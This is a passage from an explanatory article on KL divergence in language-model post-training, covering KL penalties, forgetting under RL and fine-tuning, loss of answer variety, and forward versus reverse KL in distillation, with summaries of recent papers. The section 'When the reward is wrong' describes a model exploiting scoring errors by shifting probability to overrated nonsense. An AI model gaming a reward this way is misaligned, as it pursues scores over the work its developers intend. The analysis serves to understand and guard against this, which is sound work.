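| 0.5 | (0.037, 0.163, 0.801) | 1.76 | 0.916 |
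| 0 (no penalty) | (0, 0, 1) | 2.00 | 1.609 |

With β = 1, the new distribution scores 1.35 − 0.323 = 1.027, compared with 0.7 for the old model and 0.391 for always answering C. Minimum cross-entropy updating gives the same probabilities if it starts from the old model and requires only that the average reward be 1.35.

For a language model, x is a whole answer, and there are too many possible answers to calculate Z. Training instead samples some answers, subtracts β ln [new(x)/old(x)] from the reward of each, and adjusts the network in small steps. If the network can't represent p\* exactly, the objective is highest for the version with the smallest D(new‖p\*), which is reverse KL with the tilted distribution as the target.

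The KL penalty limits the total change only if the old model stays fixed as the reference. If the engineer trains with β = 1, makes the result the new reference and trains again with β = 1, the final probabilities are the same as after one round with β = 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.323 nats in the first round and 0.179 nats in the second, but the divergence of the final model from the old one is 0.916 nats.

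### Fine-tuning on chosen examples

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, is maximum likelihood estimation, so the model's old probabilities matter only as a starting point. If every example contains answer C, the loss is lowest when the probabilities of A, B and C are (0, 0, 1), whatever they were before.

Now suppose B and C are both correct. The always-correct distribution closest to the old one is (0, 0.6, 0.4), which is the old distribution conditioned on the answer being correct. Its KL divergence from the old distribution is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. Training on examples that always use C leads to the same accuracy, but with a KL divergence of 1.609 nats.

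In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that reinforcement learning tends towards the closest solution even without a penalty, because it learns from answers the model already gives. They treat training as two alternating steps, as in the EM algorithm. The first step conditions the model's answers on success, and the second fits the model to the result. They prove that, under certain conditions, this leads to the closest model that is always correct.

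Ordinary gradient steps can lead to a different distribution. If each answer has its own adjustable score, the gradient for that score is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The scores of common correct answers therefore rise faster than those of rare ones. Starting from probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for A, B and C, very small steps lead to (0.013, 0.802, 0.185), where 98.7% of answers are correct and the ratio of B to C has grown from 1.5 to more than 4. The KL divergence from the starting distribution is then 0.73 nats, less than half what it would be if the model always answered C.

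*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar contrast in a simplified model, where reinforcement learning strengthens every valid strategy while fine-tuning strengthens only those in its training examples.

### Does the divergence predict forgetting?

A network that learns a new task often gets worse at old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with each of two methods, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, and tested them on unrelated tasks. As the new skill improved, the old abilities stayed almost the same with reinforcement learning but declined with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

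To find out why, they built a small example. They first trained a network to recognize digits and items of clothing, then trained it only on whether digits were odd or even. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many solutions were equally accurate. For each measure of change, the table shows how much of the variation in forgetting about clothing a fitted quadratic curve explained.

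| Measure of change | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| D(old‖new) on the new task | 0.96 |
| D(new‖old) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the new task | 0.80 |
| Change in weights (best of three measures) | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (best of two measures) | 0.55 |

In the language models, D(old‖new) explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which correct labels were closest to the old network's predictions and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the target matters more than the training method.

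Some connection between forgetting and KL divergence is to be expected. If the old model's probabilities for an old task were exactly right, its loss there was the entropy, so any increase in loss must be KL divergence. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) states this as an exact identity, in which forgetting equals D(old‖new) averaged over the old task's inputs. But Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence on the new task's inputs, since nobody can list everything a language model could do before. In principle, a model could keep all its answers to mathematics questions and still forget French. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds forgetting by the divergence on old-task text, and notes that the usual penalty covers only inputs from the current task.

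Later tests have given mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) trained two language models on new documents and compared divergence with forgetting in instruction-following and mathematics. The correlations were between 0.22 and 0.54 for invented news stories, but ranged from −0.55 to 0.39 for biomedical articles. Each correlation came from six versions of a model, and with six points a correlation must reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The relationship is therefore not always strong enough to detect in a small experiment, but these results don't refute it.

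The same researchers added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning on the news stories, with uneven success. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored 37.2% in mathematics before the training, 23.9% after training without the penalty, and 36.2% after training with it. The version with 7 billion parameters scored 49.9%, 24.5% and 27.6% in the same three cases.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report an apparent counterexample. The version of their model trained by reinforcement learning forgot less than the version trained by supervised fine-tuning, although its predictions diverged more from the original model's. They suggest that preserving internal mechanisms matters more. The reinforcement learning version kept about 68% of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the original had relied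 on for science questions, while the fine-tuned version kept 52%. But they studied a single model, started reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned version, and measured divergence on old tasks rather than the new one. Their old-task tests also don't measure loss, and predicted probabilities can change a lot without changing which answer the model ranks first.

There is a stronger challenge to the idea that models forget less because they learn from their own answers. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small models to imitate larger ones, using text written by either the small model or the large one. They tested two learning rates, which set the size of each training step. At the lower rate, average scores on unrelated tasks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. At a rate five times as high, they fell by 11 to 14 points. The source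 of the text made little difference. These results are compatible with a link between divergence and forgetting, since larger steps may also move the model further from its starting point. But they suggest that engineers should try a lower learning rate before generating new answers throughout training.

*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes a link between divergence and forgetting. It then shows that, for a given success rate, the model with the smallest D(old‖new) keeps the old proportions among successful answers and among failed ones, as in Jeffrey's rule.

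### Why dropping old behavior can be cheap

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) used bell curves to study forgetting and found that the number of peaks in the starting model can affect which training method forgets less. With a single peak, supervised fine-tuning could forget less than reinforcement learning, as the two-peaked example might suggest, since reverse KL can favor a model that covers only one peak. With several peaks, reinforcement learning could move one to the new task and leave the others in place.

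*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) considers a model that mixes an old component with a new one. If the training data come only from the new component, forward KL is lowest when the old component has no weight, even though the model could represent both. If old data make up 10% of the training set, the best weight for the old component is 10%, as Gibbs' inequality implies.

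A KL penalty is only a weak safeguard against losing answers. Dropping some answers and rescaling the rest is conditioning, so the KL divergence from the old model is only the negative log of the total probability that the old model gave to the remaining answers. If the old model used two methods equally often to solve a problem, dropping one of them gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At the exact optimum, answers with equal rewards keep their old proportions, but small differences in reward can have large effects. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e⁵, or about 148.

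Loss of variety is common in practice. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, trained models by reinforcement learning without a penalty. On mathematics and programming problems, the trained models were more likely than the originals to succeed on a single attempt, but less likely to succeed at least once in 64 attempts. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's chance of solving a mathematics problem ended training, on average, 17.5 percentage points below its peak on that problem.

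A KL penalty preserved most of the variety in programming, where the original models could already solve nearly every problem within 64 attempts, but it worked less well in mathematics. Shen and colleagues point out that this penalty protects what the original model could do but not what it learns during training. They instead kept training on correct answers from earlier in the run. For the Qwen model, this cut the loss from 17.5 points to 4.5, and raised success from 34.4% to 41.3% with one attempt and from 68.8% to 75.5% with 64. The extra term is forward KL from the stored answers to the model, which heavily penalizes dropping any of them.

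They also trained models by supervised fine-tuning on successful answers from a reinforcement learning run, either in their original order or shuffled. For a LLaMA model on programming problems, the average shortfall from the best level was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled one. Order matters because a single pass of gradient steps gives more weight to recent answers. It would not matter if training found the maximum likelihood estimate for all the answers together.

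### When the reward is wrong

A KL penalty also can't reliably stop a model from exploiting errors in the reward. Suppose one answer in a million is nonsense that the scoring model mistakenly gives 1,000 points, while A, B and C keep their rewards. With β = 1, nearly all the probability moves to the nonsense, for a KL divergence of about 13.8 nats. To keep its share below half, β must be above about 72. At β = 100, the nonsense still has a 2% share, but the penalty is now so strong that it also prevents the model from learning, and C is no more likely than before training.

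The problem is worse if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than exponentially as t grows. Suppose this chance is 1/t² for t above 1. Moving 0.1% of the probability to answers that score above a million raises the average score by at least about 1,000, but adds less than 0.03 nats to the KL divergence. The other 99.9% of answers are unchanged, so the model has barely improved. Moving probability this way can raise the average without limit, so Z is infinite for every β and no optimum exists.

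Errors that follow a bell curve don't cause this failure, because extreme scores are rare enough for the penalty to outweigh them. Capping the reward also prevents the failure. If the nonsense in the earlier example could score at most 2, it would remain extremely rare at β = 1. But a cap doesn't help if common bad answers get high scores.

### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and takes less compute to run. The teacher's full set of probabilities carries more information than a single chosen token, because it shows which other tokens were plausible.

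An engineer can minimize forward KL, D(teacher‖student), or reverse KL, D(student‖teacher), and can compare the models on text written by either one. Engineers often use the teacher's text with forward KL and the student's text with reverse KL, because those pairings follow from the chain rule for whole texts. But they can compute either direction from the two models' next-token probabilities on any text.

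The direction affects how quickly the student corrects a mistake. Under forward KL, the gradient for a token's score is the usual predicted minus target, here s − t, where s is the student's probability and t the teacher's. Under reverse KL, it is

s [ln(s/t) − D(student‖teacher)].

Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the teacher gives one a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.001. The gradient for that token is −0.899 under forward KL but only about −0.009 under reverse KL, so with reverse KL the student learns very little about a token it almost never produces.

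Piskorz and colleagues found forward KL more reliable than reverse KL when they distilled models with 8 billion parameters into models with 1 billion. Across settings, average accuracy on the trained tasks ranged from 71% to 73% with forward KL and from 35% to 72% with reverse KL. Forward KL also gave larger gains when the smaller model had several attempts. Training the smaller model on its own text helped on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle with either KL direction.

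### How the direction changes a student's certainty

Suppose high-pressure and low-pressure days are equally common, and a teacher with a barometer forecasts a 2% chance of rain on high-pressure days and 40% on low-pressure days. The student has no barometer, so it must give the same forecast every day.

| Forecaster | Chance of rain | Average entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2% or 40% | 0.386 |
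| Student trained with forward KL | 21% | 0.514 |
| Student trained with reverse KL | 10.4% | 0.335 |

The first student is less certain than the teacher, and the second is more certain. For the first student, the average KL divergence from the teacher is 0.128 nats, exactly the difference between their entropies.

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, prove that this equality holds in general for forward KL. It requires a softmax model whose scores can all be multiplied by a common factor, as in standard language models, and training that has reached a point where small changes no longer lower the loss. The proof has four steps:

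1. Multiply all the student's scores by 1 + ε. At such a point, this does not change the average loss, to a first approximation.
2. The rate of change is the student's average score when the student's probabilities do the averaging, minus the average when the teacher's do. Over all contexts, these two averages must therefore be equal.
3. In each context, the student's log-probabilities are its scores minus a constant. Their average is therefore also the same under the student's probabilities as under the teacher's, so the student's entropy equals its cross-entropy against the teacher.
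4. Cross-entropy is the teacher's entropy plus KL divergence, so the student's average entropy exceeds the teacher's by the remaining divergence.

The result is about averages over contexts. A student can still be too certain in some contexts if it is too uncertain in others.

### A language model's entropy and its loss

Ordinary language-model training also minimizes forward KL, with the unknown distribution of real text as the teacher. At the end of training, the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions should therefore equal its cross-entropy loss on the training data.

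Training usually stops before the loss has fully settled, so Zucchet and Linderman checked this on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion. For each saved version, they averaged entropy and loss over about two million tokens. The two matched closely on the data each model had last trained on. Larger models had a lower loss and therefore a lower entropy.

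After supervised fine-tuning, the OLMo models' entropy matched their loss on the fine-tuning data but no longer matched their loss on the original training data. Although forward KL raises entropy relative to the teacher, the models' entropy fell during fine-tuning because the fine-tuning data were less varied than ordinary text.

Zucchet and Linderman conclude that pretrained models err by spreading some probability over tokens that real text would not contain, rather than by being overconfident. However, a wrong model can also pass this test, as the uniform model of the four-letter source did, and we can't determine the irreducible loss from the match.

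### When reverse KL lowers entropy

Reverse KL has no such identity. To study it, Zucchet and Linderman trained a small model with a vocabulary of 64 tokens to imitate a different set of teacher probabilities in each context. Reverse KL usually made the student more certain than the teacher. But when there were too many contexts to learn, or the teacher spread its probability over many tokens, the student became less certain. The same would happen in the weather example if the teacher's forecasts were 30% and 70%, because both students would say 50%. When the student could match the teacher almost perfectly, the direction of the KL divergence made hardly any difference.

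They then used mathematics problems to distill Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters into a student with 0.6 billion. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whether or not the student wrote the training text. Using the student's own text raised entropy slightly, but this effect was only a third to a half as large as that of the choice of KL. If a student's output becomes less varied when it learns from its own text, the cause is therefore probably reverse KL, which is usually used with that method. Each combination had only one training run, but the pattern was the same for all three teachers.

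The direction of the KL divergence matters most in self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student that is also given extra information, such as a correct solution. This information makes the teacher's predictions more certain. Training the student to match them makes its predictions more certain too, as are those of the next teacher, which is a copy of that student.

Zucchet and Linderman tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model on chemistry questions. Entropy collapsed when the loss was reverse KL or when the teacher was always the latest version of the student. It stayed stable when the teacher was a slowly changing average of past students and the loss was a compromise between forward and reverse KL. As long as entropy did not collapse, accuracy differed by only a few percentage points between settings.

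To save computing time, engineers often compare only the tokens that the student considers most likely. If they combine the other tokens into one category, the student's entropy rises as they compare fewer tokens. If they instead ignore the other tokens and rescale the probabilities of those they compare, the entropy stays roughly the same.
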